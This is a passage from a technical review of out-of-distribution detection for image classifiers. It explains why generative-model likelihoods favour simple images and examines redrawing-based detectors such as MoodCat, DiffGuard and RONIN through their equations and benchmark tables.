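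$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \Vert p_\theta) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \Vert p_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

The KL divergences measure how badly the model fits each kind of data, and the entropy $H$ measures how spread out the data are. In the toy example, the right-hand side is $0.318 - 0 - 0.693 = -0.375$. The second term is zero because the model fits the ID data perfectly, but the lower entropy of the OOD data outweighs the model's poor fit to them.

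For real images, file size is a convenient stand-in for this kind of simplicity. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, compared the likelihoods from models trained on CIFAR-10 with the images' sizes after lossless compression. The correlation was below −0.9, strong enough that compressed size alone would detect OOD images about as well as the models did. When they averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks, the likelihood rose steadily as the images became simpler.

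A model can assign house numbers a high likelihood and never generate one because the likelihood is a density, and the probability of a region also depends on its volume. For example, a distribution could have a broad peak of width 1 that holds nearly all the probability, and a second peak of width one billionth that holds one millionth of it. The density at the narrow peak would be about 1,000 times higher, but only about one in a million draws would land there. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* that simple OOD images lie in regions like the narrow peak. These images vary in fewer independent directions than the ID images do, so a model can give them a high density while the region as a whole has almost no probability. This also explains why the reversal appears when the OOD data are simpler than the ID data and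 not when they are more complex.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) points out that a model's own samples can lie far from its most likely image. In the toy model with 3,072 pixel values, the most likely image has every value at zero. The distance from that image to a random draw is nearly always close to $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55. An unusually high likelihood should therefore also count as evidence that an image is out of distribution.

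### Repairing the likelihood

Serrà and colleagues subtract the compressed size $L(x)$, measured in bits per dimension, from the model's figure:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

An image now looks in-distribution only if the trained model encodes it in fewer bits than a general-purpose compressor does. Both need few bits to encode a house-number image, so these images lose their advantage. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, rose from 8.3% to 95.0%.

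The gain against CIFAR-100 was much smaller, from 58.2% to 73.6% with Glow and from 52.6% to 53.5% with PixelCNN++. Part of Glow's 73.6% may also reflect a difference between training images and new images rather than between known and unknown classes. Serrà and colleagues used CIFAR-10's training images as the in-distribution set, and the same score separated those from new CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 61.8%.

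Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replace the compressor with a second generative model. They train it on ID images in which they have changed randomly chosen pixels, so that it learns general background statistics but little about the objects. The score is the ratio of the two likelihoods:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)}$$

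A low ratio indicates an OOD image. If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels, leaving mainly that of the object. Using the ratio raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 9.5% to 93.1%. Ren and colleagues tuned the method's settings, such as the share of pixels to change, on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 as a substitute for OOD data. They found a similar problem in bacterial DNA sequences, where the likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, and the ratio raised the AUROC from 62.6% to 75.5%.

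These repairs have performed less well in later comparisons. Kim and Yoon tested several of them with the same type of flow on ten dataset pairs, including MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and CelebA (celebrity faces). The table gives the AUROC for three of the pairs, with the ID dataset named first.

| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST |
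|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.6% | 63.5% | 97.9% |
| Complexity correction | 79.4% | 62.5% | 34.1% |
| Typicality of the likelihood | 88.7% | 36.3% | 96.9% |
| Likelihood ratio | 85.1% | 70.2% | 8.7% |

Plain likelihood fails to detect images of house numbers, and every correction improves on it there. But the complexity correction and the likelihood ratio fail on clothing, which plain likelihood detects almost perfectly. The typicality score works on clothing but rates faces as more in-distribution than the in-distribution images themselves.

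Kim and Yoon's fix adds random noise to each image before the flow scores it, with more noise for images that look less like the training data. They measure that resemblance with features from a network trained on ImageNet. The AUROC against SVHN reached 99.2%, and 99.4% when they discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise. The resemblance measure alone scored 99.5%, so the flow contributed nothing useful on this pair of datasets. The experiment is good evidence that a flow's likelihood mostly reflects how noisy its input is.

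In medical imaging, Abdi and colleagues found that Glow's likelihood averaged 56.3% on near-OOD images and 35.4% on far-OOD images across six datasets. A typicality score based on the gradient of the log-likelihood averaged 77.3% on near-OOD images and 86.2% on far-OOD images. A scan from another kind of equipment can easily be simpler than the training images, which may explain why likelihood did worse on far-OOD images even though they are supposed to be easier to detect.

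Researchers have not settled the matter. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity strongly affects diffusion models too, and applies a corrected ratio to them. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) again finds the reversal strongest when the ID data are more complex than the OOD data. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treats the reversal as a limit on likelihood scores, and argues for keeping many of the model's internal likelihoods instead of one total.

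### Why a good reconstruction proves little

Reconstruction scores avoid densities. They assume that an autoencoder or diffusion model trained only on ID images will redraw anything else badly.

Simple images are easy to reconstruct, whatever they show. An autoencoder that has learned to reproduce the edges and textures of photographs can easily reproduce a digit on a plain background. Liu and colleagues tested an autoencoder's squared error with CIFAR-10 as ID, and the AUROC was 2.5% against SVHN and 51.0% against CIFAR-100. With SVHN as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, it was 98.1%. Likelihood shows almost the same pattern.

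Javid and colleagues show that the fault doesn't lie only in imperfect training. They consider an ideal denoiser, which always returns the average of the clean ID images that could have produced the noisy input. The difference between its average squared errors on OOD and ID images is

$$\Delta = (u_{\mathrm{OOD}} - u_{\mathrm{ID}}) + m, \qquad m \ge 0$$

Here $u_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ and $u_{\mathrm{ID}}$ are the errors that would remain if each kind of image had its own ideal denoiser, and $m$ is the extra error from using the ID denoiser on OOD images. If the OOD images are much easier to denoise, the bracketed term is negative and can outweigh $m$, giving the OOD images the lower error. The likelihood identity has the same structure, in which the simplicity of the OOD data can offset a mismatch term.

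For example, suppose the ID data consist of the values −1 and +1 in equal numbers, and every OOD value is 0. Under heavy noise, the denoiser can't recover which ID value it started from, so it returns about 0. Its squared error is then about 1 for ID values and about 0 for OOD values, although OOD values should have the larger error. Under light noise, it returns whichever of −1 and +1 is closer, and OOD values do have the larger error. Whether the score works can therefore depend on the amount of noise alone.

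Better models don't remove the difficulty, because a model that copies images more faithfully may also copy OOD images more faithfully. Abdi and colleagues warn that diffusion models can accurately redraw diseased tissue that they are supposed to fail to reproduce. In the MoodCat paper, Yang and colleagues object that earlier detectors can't guarantee poor reconstructions of OOD images without knowing what those images are. MoodCat's generator is meant to follow the predicted label instead, so a faithful copy of an OOD teapot would be a failure. Liu and colleagues' detector hides part of the image but uses no label, so its model can fill the gap with whatever suits the visible part.

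### The link between the label and the hidden pixels

Some probability theory shows what the label can add in the ideal case. Let $v$ be the visible part of an image, $h$ the hidden part and $y$ the predicted label. All probabilities refer to the ID images, as a perfect generator would have learned them. The joint probability of the hidden part and the label can be written in two ways:

$$p(h \mid v, y)\, p(y \mid v) = p(h, y \mid v) = p(y \mid v, h)\, p(h \mid v)$$

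Dividing both sides by $p(y \mid v)$ and $p(h \mid v)$ gives

$$\frac{p(h \mid v, y)}{p(h \mid v)} = \frac{p(y \mid v, h)}{p(y \mid v)}$$

The left side measures how much more probable the hidden pixels become when the generator receives the label, and the right side measures how much more probable the label becomes when a classifier receives the hidden pixels. If the classifier gives "frog" a probability of 0.5 from the visible part of a picture and 0.9 from the complete picture, the ratio is $0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8$, so the label makes the hidden pixels 1.8 times as probable.

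But $v$ and $h$ together make up the whole image, so $p(y \mid v, h)$ is an ideal classifier's confidence. Like a softmax, it assigns no probability to "none of these". A detector built on this ratio would therefore assume that the image belongs to one of the known classes, which is what it was meant to check.

In a hypothetical case with two classes, frog and truck, one input shows a real frog and the other a teapot. Given only the visible part of either image, both labels are equally probable.

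| Quantity | Frog | Teapot |
|---|---|---|
| $p(h \mid v, \text{frog})$ | $9 \times 10^{-10}$ | $9 \times 10^{-1000}$ |
| $p(h \mid v, \text{truck})$ | $1 \times 10^{-10}$ | $1 \times 10^{-1000}$ |
| $p(h \mid v)$, the average of the two | $5 \times 10^{-10}$ | $5 \times 10^{-1000}$ |
| Ratio for the label "frog" | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The teapot's hidden half is extremely improbable under both the "frog" and "truck" labels, but the ratio of the two probabilities cancels this out. The ratio reflects only that the hidden half looks slightly more like a frog than a truck.

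The ratio is much better suited to adversarial examples than to OOD images, because a perfect generator would give an adversarial example's wrong label almost no probability. If that label's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.001 once the hidden part is included, the ratio is 0.002 and the attack is obvious. With an OOD image, the classifier picks the best of several bad labels. If it agrees with the ideal probabilities, the chosen label has a probability of at least 0.1 in a ten-class problem, so the ratio can't fall below 0.1. Real classifiers and generators are separate networks and may disagree, so the generator is a useful check on the classifier, but it compares only the same ten classes.

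The obvious alternative is to use $p(h \mid v, y)$ itself, which would expose the teapot immediately. Taking logarithms shows what this score contains:

$$\log p(h \mid v, y) = \log p(h \mid v) + \log \frac{p(y \mid v, h)}{p(y \mid v)}$$

The first term on the right is a likelihood for the hidden pixels, so it again favours simple images. A smooth grey patch can get a higher density than the mottled skin of a real frog. The label term is also much smaller. A ratio of 1.8 adds less than one bit and a ratio of 0.1 subtracts about 3.3 bits, whereas Glow's log-likelihood for house numbers was on average about 3,300 bits per image higher than for CIFAR-10 photographs.

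### Comparing images instead of probabilities

Detectors such as MoodCat measure the distance between the input and the regenerated image, rather than computing the ratio or the density. The Bayes identity does not limit this distance, so it can be large for the teapot even though the ratio is 1.8.

The bias towards simple images can remain, depending on how the detector compares the input with the synthesis. In the earlier toy model, suppose the generator draws each pixel value from a standard Gaussian, independently of the input. The average squared difference between the synthesis and an ID image is $1 + 1 = 2$ per value, while for the low-variance OOD image it is $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$. The OOD image is closer to the synthesis on average, so squared pixel error wrongly favours it, as likelihood does.

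Perceptual distances such as LPIPS compare features from a pretrained network, which capture patterns such as edges and textures. A smooth patch differs from mottled skin on these measures because it lacks the texture, and its closeness to the average pixel value does little to reduce the distance. This is a sensible way to address the problem, but there is no guarantee that ID images will be closer to their syntheses than OOD images are. A real frog image may differ from its synthesis because the hidden region contains something unexpected, such as a person's hand. MoodCat also accepted cattle as a horse because they were close enough to their synthesis.

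The pretrained network also brings in outside knowledge, because it was trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, many of them missing from the protected classifier's list. In Kim and Yoon's experiment, features from such a network detected house numbers almost perfectly without a generator. When a redrawing detector uses LPIPS, some of its success may also come from these features rather than from the label or the synthesis.

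## Using pretrained diffusion models as the generator

Yang and colleagues trained MoodCat's generator only on images of 32 × 32 pixels. A 256 × 256 ImageNet photograph has 64 times as many colour values, and its label can be any of 1,000 classes instead of 10 or 100. Gao and colleagues, two of whom had worked on MoodCat, judged its method unsuitable at that scale because, they argued, the image and the label it is conditioned on can conflict and make the GAN hard to train. They did not include a retrained MoodCat in their ImageNet tests, so their experiments do not test this claim.

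The DiffGuard detector uses pretrained diffusion models from other groups without changing their weights. The image and the label enter separately at test time, so an operator can adjust the balance between them without retraining. DiffGuard has two ImageNet versions. One uses the Guided Diffusion Model (GDM), which works directly on pixels and has no label input. The other uses a latent diffusion model (LDM), which accepts a label and works on a compressed form of the image. An autoencoder compresses the image first and expands the result at the end.

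### Turning the image into noise and back

DiffGuard computes a noisy version of the input from which the diffusion model can recover the input, because starting from random noise would give an unrelated picture. It relies on the denoising diffusion implicit model (DDIM), which runs a trained diffusion network without adding fresh random noise at each step. The starting noise therefore fully determines the final image (*Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, 2026).

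At step $t$, the network estimates the noise $\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$ in the noisy image $x_t$. Rearranging the formula that blends an image with noise gives an estimate of the clean image:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1 - \alpha_t}\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

A denoising step mixes this estimate with a smaller share of the same noise:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\, \hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1 - \alpha_{t-1}}\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

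DDIM inversion, which *An Iteration-Free Fixed-Point Estimator for Diffusion Inversion* (2025) describes as running this deterministic process backwards, mixes in a larger share instead:

$$x_{t+1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t+1}}\, \hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1 - \alpha_{t+1}}\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.90 at a step where $\alpha_t = 0.64$, and the network estimates its noise as 0.5. The clean estimate is $(0.90 - 0.6 \times 0.5)/0.8 = 0.75$. If the next step has $\alpha_{t+1} = 0.36$, inversion gives $0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.85$. To denoise the pixel, the network estimates the noise again from the noisier image. If it returns 0.5, the denoising step gives exactly 0.90, but if it returns 0.4, the result is about 0.95.

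Inversion is therefore approximate. With many small steps, the noise estimates at neighbouring steps are close, so *Inversion-DPO* (2025) argues that the return run is likely to recover the original image.

Partial noising replaces MoodCat's mask as the way to give the generator room to change the picture. The mask removes one region completely, while noising weakens the whole image, fine detail first and overall layout last. Unlike masking, inversion stores the hidden content in the noise pattern, and unguided denoising recovers most of it. Even an OOD image would come back nearly unchanged, so inversion alone would detect very little. The changes that reveal an OOD image have to come from steering the denoising towards the predicted label.

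### Two ways to steer towards a label

A diffusion network's noise estimate also indicates how to make a noisy image more probable. Approximately,

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t) \approx -\sqrt{1 - \alpha_t}\, \nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t)$$

The gradient $\nabla_{x_t}$ gives the direction in which small changes to $x_t$ raise the logarithm fastest. To make the image more probable for a given label $y$, Bayes' rule requires adding the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x_t)$, which a classifier can supply. The resulting method is classifier guidance:

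$$\hat{\epsilon}(x_t) = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) - s\sqrt{1 - \alpha_t}\, \nabla_{x_t} \log p_\phi(y \mid x_t)$$

Here $\phi$ is the guiding classifier and $s$ is the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the classifier steers the image. Gao and colleagues print a plus sign before the gradient term, but steering towards the label requires a minus sign because the clean-image estimate subtracts the noise.

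Putting $\hat{\epsilon}$ into the formula for $\hat{x}_0$ shows that guidance shifts the clean estimate by $s(1 - \alpha_t)/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ times the gradient. That factor is $0.45s$ at $\alpha_t = 0.64$ and $4.8s$ at $\alpha_t = 0.04$. The same gradient therefore moves the estimate more than ten times as far at the noisier step.

Classifier-free guidance doesn't need a separate classifier. It uses a diffusion network that accepts either a label or an empty label $\emptyset$, and exaggerates the difference between the two noise estimates:

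$$\tilde{\epsilon}(x_t, y) = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \emptyset) + \omega\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \emptyset)\right]$$

The guidance scale is now written $\omega$. At $\omega = 0$ the label has no effect, $\omega = 1$ gives the ordinary label-conditioned estimate, and larger values move the estimate further in the direction the label shifts it. If the network estimates a noise value of 0.2 without the label and 0.3 with it, $\omega = 4$ gives 0.6.

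DiffGuard inverts the image without a label and then applies one of these rules while denoising. The GDM version uses classifier guidance, while the LDM version and a smaller diffusion model for CIFAR-10 use classifier-free guidance. Gao and colleagues added three techniques to make the guidance useful for OOD detection, two for the GDM version and one for the LDM version.

### Taking the gradient from the protected classifier

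Classifier guidance normally uses a classifier trained on noisy images, because ordinary classifiers quickly lose accuracy as noise increases. Gao and colleagues found that such a classifier and the ResNet50 network they wanted to protect gave different labels to nearly 35% of ImageNet's validation images. Gradients from the noise-trained classifier may therefore push an image towards features unrelated to the ResNet50's prediction.

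DiffGuard therefore takes the gradient from the protected classifier $C$. To avoid the problem with noise, it gives $C$ the estimated clean image $\hat{x}_0$ instead of $x_t$. It also applies random cutout, which blanks out patches of that estimate:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p_C\left(y \mid \mathrm{cutout}(\hat{x}_0(x_t))\right)$$

As the noise increased, ResNet50's accuracy fell much more slowly on estimates of the clean images than on the noisy images. But without cutout, ResNet50's gradient was weak and flat, which made it hard to change what the image showed. Cutout produced a stronger and sharper gradient, and DiffGuard can add up the gradients from several cutouts.

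The gradient may be weak partly because of the softmax. The derivative of $\log p_y$ with respect to the label's own logit is $1 - p_y$, which can be close to 0 because $y$ is the classifier's first choice. At $p_y = 0.99$ the derivative is 0.01. If blanking a patch lowers $p_y$ to 0.6, the derivative becomes 0.4, or 40 times as large. If this explanation is right, classifier guidance would have the most trouble with OOD images that the classifier labels very confidently, which confidence scores also miss.

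Gao and colleagues tested both parts of the method on four OOD datasets, with ImageNet as the in-distribution dataset. Species and iNaturalist contain living things, OpenImage-O contains varied photographs, and ImageNet-O contains images selected because classifiers handle them badly. The figures are AUROC percentages.

| Gradient computed with | Species | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-O | Average |
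|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 66.45 | 64.80 | 48.80 | 42.30 | 55.59 |
| Cutout only | 71.16 | 85.77 | 74.17 | 56.06 | 71.79 |
| Clean estimate only | 71.95 | 84.11 | 80.72 | 63.82 | 75.15 |
| Both | 73.19 | 85.81 | 82.32 | 65.23 | 76.64 |

Without cutout or the clean estimate, the average is only slightly better than guessing. Either one alone recovers most of the gain, so their benefits partly overlap. On iNaturalist, cutout alone does as well as the two combined. Adding cutout to the clean estimate raises the average by only 1.5 points, but this increase is unlikely to be due to chance, because the full method's average had a standard deviation of 0.13 points over four runs.

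Gao and colleagues' pictures agree with these figures. They steered ImageNet photographs towards deliberately wrong labels, as a stand-in for OOD images. With neither part, the photographs did not visibly change. With both parts, they took on features of the wrong class, but stayed almost unchanged when steered towards the correct label.

### Stopping the inversion early

If the image is too noisy, the classifier can't recognise anything even in the clean estimate. The GDM version also sometimes adds unrealistic features from the classifier to the synthesis, according to *Supplementary for DIFFGUARD*. Gao and colleagues therefore stopped the inversion before the image became pure noise. Stopping earlier preserves the input better but leaves fewer steps in which guidance can change it.

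Gao and colleagues chose an adaptive rule over a fixed stopping step. After each inversion step, DiffGuard compares the noisy image with the input, and it starts denoising once the damage passes a threshold, typically around step 600 of 1,000. Damage can be measured with DISTS or with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls as the mean squared difference between two images rises. The PSNR thresholds they tested, 5.89 and 6.39 decibels, correspond to a typical pixel error of about half the full brightness range.

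The adaptive rule helps because ID images degraded faster than OOD images in the paper's tests. ID images therefore get fewer guided steps and stay largely intact, while OOD images get more steps and change more.

Some of this advantage may have little to do with the images' subjects. If pixel values run from −1 to 1 and the noise is unrelated to the image, the expected squared difference per pixel value is

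$$(1 - \sqrt{\alpha_t})^2\, \overline{x_0^2} + 1 - \alpha_t$$

where $\overline{x_0^2}$ is the mean of the squared pixel values in the input. Strongly contrasting images have a high mean and so reach the threshold sooner. At $\alpha_t = 0.04$, a mean of 0.5 gives a difference of 1.28 and a mean of 0.1 gives 1.02, or nearly 1 decibel apart. That is twice the gap between the two tested PSNR thresholds. A PSNR rule would thus give extra guided steps to greyish, low-contrast images even if they were ID.

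Detection was sensitive to the rule for stopping the inversion. Raising the PSNR threshold from 5.89 to 6.39 decibels, which stops the inversion earlier, increased the average AUROC from 60.0% to 66.2%. DISTS gave about 70% at both tested thresholds, and combining it with PSNR gave 72.3%. PSNR worked better on Species and DISTS on the other three datasets.

These averages use whichever of three image distances worked best for each OOD dataset, a choice that an operator couldn't make without OOD examples. The comparison also has no baseline with a fixed stopping step, so it doesn't show how much the adaptive rule adds.

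### Limiting the label to part of the image

How well classifier-free guidance works depends heavily on its scale $\omega$. If the scale is too low, OOD images barely change, and if it is too high, even ID images change drastically. The LDM version usually produces realistic images, but it sometimes alters ID images even when their labels are correct.

DiffGuard reduces this damage with a class activation map (CAM), a heat map of the regions that contributed most to the classifier's prediction. It applies the label only where the map is high. Let $m$ be 1 in those regions and 0 elsewhere:

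$$\tilde{\epsilon}(x_t, y) = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \emptyset) + \omega\, m \odot \left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \emptyset)\right]$$

In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the map might cover the dog's head and body. Guidance then acts only there, and ordinary DDIM denoising restores the lawn. If the label is correct, the guided region already fits the class and should change little. In an OOD image, DiffGuard redraws the region that led the classifier to its wrong label. Classifier-free guidance doesn't use the protected classifier's gradients, so without the map the classifier would contribute only the label to the synthesis.

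A higher cut-point on the map makes the guided region smaller. Gao and colleagues got the best average AUROC at a cut-point of about 0.2, whether they used 25 or 50 denoising steps. Guiding a much smaller region left too little of the mismatch visible, and guiding the whole image also worked less well.

The number of steps had a similar optimum. When Gao and colleagues varied it from 5 to 100 for the LDM version, the AUROC peaked at 25 steps and then declined. More steps usually produce better images, but each guided step also pushes the image further towards the label. Gao and colleagues suggest that the extra steps distort the images too much. They used 25 steps in their main results, so those results may benefit from a setting chosen by its performance on OOD images.

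The best number of steps doesn't carry over to every detector. DiffGuard's GDM version generally did better with more steps, and its main results use a 100-step schedule. *Beyond Perceptual Distance* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a related detector, DDR, which also regenerates an image from its predicted label but compares the original and regenerated images inside the protected classifier. DDR's detection also improved with more steps. However, its default is 24 steps, close to the best value for DiffGuard's LDM version, so the two findings may conflict less than they seem to.

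### RONIN: repainting a detected object

A street scene can contain a dozen objects, only one of which is unfamiliar. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting* (Nguyen, Zhou et al., 2024) introduces RONIN, which checks these labels one class at a time. In one example, a detector not trained to recognize deer labels two deer "sheep".

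RONIN hides the central part of each box, leaving a thin border of the object and its surroundings visible. It then fills the gap with an inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 2, a model that generates images from text, using the predicted label in the prompt. The hidden region starts as random noise, and the model removes the noise in 20 steps:

$$x_{t-1} = m \odot \tilde{x}_{t-1} + s$$

Here $\tilde{x}_{t-1}$ is the model's denoised image, $m$ is now 1 in the hidden region and 0 elsewhere, and $s$ contains the visible pixels. Each step therefore restores the visible pixels and keeps the model's output only in the hidden region. With the prompt "sheep", the model should paint sheep where the deer stood, whereas if a car is correctly labelled, it should paint a car again.

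RONIN may repaint a car as a different car because, unlike DDIM inversion, it retains no information about the hidden pixels. Its score therefore uses learned image and text features to compare the original object, the repainted object and the label's name with one another.

RONIN groups objects by predicted label, masks all members of a group together, and repaints them in one run, which saves computation in crowded scenes. A picture with twelve cars and three pedestrians needs two runs instead of fifteen, and the number of runs never exceeds the number of known classes.

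Nguyen and colleagues compared the two procedures on two ID datasets: Pascal VOC, which has 20 classes of everyday objects and animals, and BDD-100k, which has 10 classes from road scenes. The OOD objects came from images in MS-COCO and OpenImages. Grouping raised the AUROC on Pascal VOC and lowered it on BDD-100k, by less than one percentage point in each case. It also reduced the FPR@95 in all four comparisons, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. Hiding neighbouring objects together seems to do little harm, even though it removes some of the context that could help the model repaint each one.

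### Excluding near misses in the prompt

A text prompt can also specify what the new object should not resemble, which is useful for near-OOD objects. A zebra labelled "horse" may pass the test if the model generates a horse that looks a lot like a zebra. For each known label, Nguyen and colleagues asked GPT-4 for five similar classes outside the detector's list. Their example for "horse" is donkey, zebra, mule, pony and camel. They then added "does not look like" and the five names to the original prompt, which was "Generate an" followed by the label.

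They tried this on a small set of hand-picked pairs, such as horses and zebras, dogs and foxes, and cats and raccoons or tigers. The object detector found 245 ID and 265 OOD objects in these images. The longer prompt raised the AUROC from 96.86% to 98.03% and lowered the FPR@95 from 7.79% to 5.66%, which means about six fewer OOD objects were wrongly accepted as ID.

The test also favours the method, because zebras appear both on the exclusion list and among the OOD objects. The longer prompt might not help detect an animal that nobody listed. Some exclusions could even make ID images harder to repaint. A pony is a small horse, so telling the model to avoid ponies may make it worse at repainting horses.

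### Swapping the generator

RONIN needs no training of its own, so users can replace its generator with a newer one. Nguyen and colleagues did this with Pascal VOC as the in-distribution dataset. The table gives the AUROC for MS-COCO and OpenImages objects.

| Generator | Steps | MS-COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstaFlow | 1 | 88.03% | 90.35% |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 20 | 89.92% | 91.62% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20 | 91.36% | 92.36% |
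| Stable Diffusion 2 | 5 | 92.35% | 92.32% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 20 | 92.28% | 93.30% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 20 | 94.01% | 94.43% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that RONIN doesn't depend on any specific model or on high-quality synthesis. It works in all six settings, but its performance varies with the generator. AUROC is 6.0 points higher on MS-COCO and 4.1 points higher on OpenImages with Stable Diffusion 3 than with InstaFlow, and results improve with each newer release among the three versions of Stable Diffusion.

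The number of steps matters much less. With 5 steps instead of 20, Stable Diffusion 2 does about as well on MS-COCO and loses one point on OpenImages. This is probably because RONIN starts the hidden region from pure noise, so the prompt shapes the new object from the first step. DiffGuard starts from a noisy version of the input, and the number of guided steps helps determine how far the image moves away from that input.

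### Training on ID images or on web images

DiffGuard's GDM was trained only on ImageNet, while Stable Diffusion was trained on a huge collection of captioned web images. A model trained only on ID images has had little training in generating anything else, so it might pull an OOD image towards the known classes even when the label guidance is weak.

This pull seems weak for ImageNet because its images are so varied. Fang and colleagues tested Liu and colleagues' unlabelled inpainting detector with a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet. The detector's AUROC averaged 54.5% across the same four OOD datasets, close to random guessing, because the model also restored the hidden parts of OOD images well. Limiting the training data to ID images therefore doesn't remove the need for a label.

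It can also be hard to tell what data a pretrained model was trained on. In the DiffGuard paper, Gao and colleagues state that all their diffusion models were trained only on ID data. After a user pointed out that the LDM had used OpenImages in pretraining, they acknowledged it, and the documentation for their code includes a warning that the model might not suit OOD benchmarks. One of their four OOD datasets, OpenImage-O, comes from OpenImages. Fang and colleagues excluded latent diffusion models from their tests because the autoencoder had been trained on far more than ImageNet.

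This overlap probably didn't inflate DiffGuard's scores. An autoencoder trained on similar photographs should reproduce them more faithfully, which would make OOD images harder to detect. The LDM version did score lower than the GDM version on OpenImage-O, at 73.9% against 82.3%. But the two versions also use different guidance, so we can't attribute the gap to the training data alone.

RONIN deliberately uses a generator that can draw objects outside the ID classes. Stable Diffusion can draw a deer, so the surroundings and visible border of a deer could lead it to paint another one. Only the prompt, which names the predicted class "sheep", steers it away from doing so. But RONIN needs no ID training images, and an operator can add a class by typing its name. The generator's broad training also makes the exclusion prompts possible, because a model can only avoid painting a zebra if it has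 learned what one looks like.

The class name is then the generator's only information about the class. Nguyen and colleagues replaced some British names with American ones, such as "aeroplane" with "airplane", to suit CLIP, the image-and-text model in RONIN's score. Names for everyday objects are easy to adapt like this. But a generator trained on web data would not have learned what a factory's internal code for a type of defect refers to, whereas a model trained on labelled pictures of the defects could learn it.

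## What to hide and how much: the role of the mask

The mask determines how much of the picture the generator has to fill in. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier labels a teapot "frog". If the mask covers only a few pixels of the spout, the generator can restore the teapot from the surrounding pixels, whatever the label. If the mask covers the whole picture, the generator has only the label and generates an arbitrary frog. The mismatch reveals that the teapot is out-of-distribution, but an arbitrary frog won't match a real frog photograph either, because the real frog may be a different colour and face the other way.

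If nothing is hidden, a generator that copies perfectly returns every image unchanged, so every distance is zero and the AUROC is 50%. If everything is hidden, the detector compares an ID image with another random member of its class, and an OOD image with a random member of a wrong class. This can still work if the comparison ignores differences within a class. A detector without a label is at a disadvantage because it compares every input with a random image from any of the known classes.

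### A gain of about one point in MoodCat

MoodCat hides a random 10% to 30% of each image, or roughly 100 to 300 of its 1,024 pixels. Yang and colleagues tested the mask's effect by switching it on and off, both while training the generator and at test time.

| Masks in training | Mask at test time | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 90.79% | 40.67% |
| No | Random, 10–30% | 90.99% | 38.57% |
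| Yes | None | 91.52% | 37.74% |
| Yes | Fixed ratio, 10% | 91.64% | 37.50% |
| Yes | Fixed ratio, 30% | 91.44% | 36.16% |
| Yes | Random, 10–30% | 91.78% | 36.15% |

Masking images during both training and testing raises the AUROC by 1.0 point and lowers the FPR@95 by 4.5 points. Training with masks alone raises the AUROC by 0.73 points, and hiding part of the test image adds only 0.26. The random-mask figures have a reported spread of almost 0.2 points, so the test-time gain is barely larger than the noise.

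The results don't fit well with the usual explanation, that hiding part of a car leaves room to draw a stop sign. They fit better with the other reason for masking, that masked training makes the encoder summarise the picture as a whole.

In the appendix, Yang and colleagues compare several mask styles, using CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data, CIFAR-100 as out-of-distribution data and Tiny-ImageNet as extra training data. "Patches" hides small pieces scattered across the image, and "shuffling" rearranges the image instead of hiding anything.

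| Style | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.26% | 40.53% |
| Fixed ratio, 10% | 91.33% | 40.20% |
| Fixed ratio, 30% | 91.56% | 39.57% |
| Patches, 30% | 91.34% | 39.81% |
| Shuffling | 88.73% | 44.14% |
| Random, 10–30% | 91.66% | 39.48% |

Random masks again perform best, but only by 0.4 points over no mask. Only shuffling has a large effect. It hurts performance, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the broken continuity of the image. They criticize patches for the same reason, although patches do no worse than leaving the image whole.

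In Yang and colleagues' experiments, masking improves MoodCat's performance a little, fairly consistently, while removing the label lowers it by about 26 points. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that masking plays an important role. The mask probably adds little because MoodCat's encoder already discards most of the image's detail. A 30% mask leaves about 2,150 of the image's 3,072 colour values, and the encoder then compresses these into 128 numbers, so the generator couldn't copy the input exactly even without a mask.

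The mask can also cause the detector to reject an ID image. In some of the failures that Yang and colleagues show, the mask happened to cover the whole object, so the generator had nothing to work from. MoodCat draws only one mask per image, so it cannot correct for an unlucky one.

### Lift, Map, Detect

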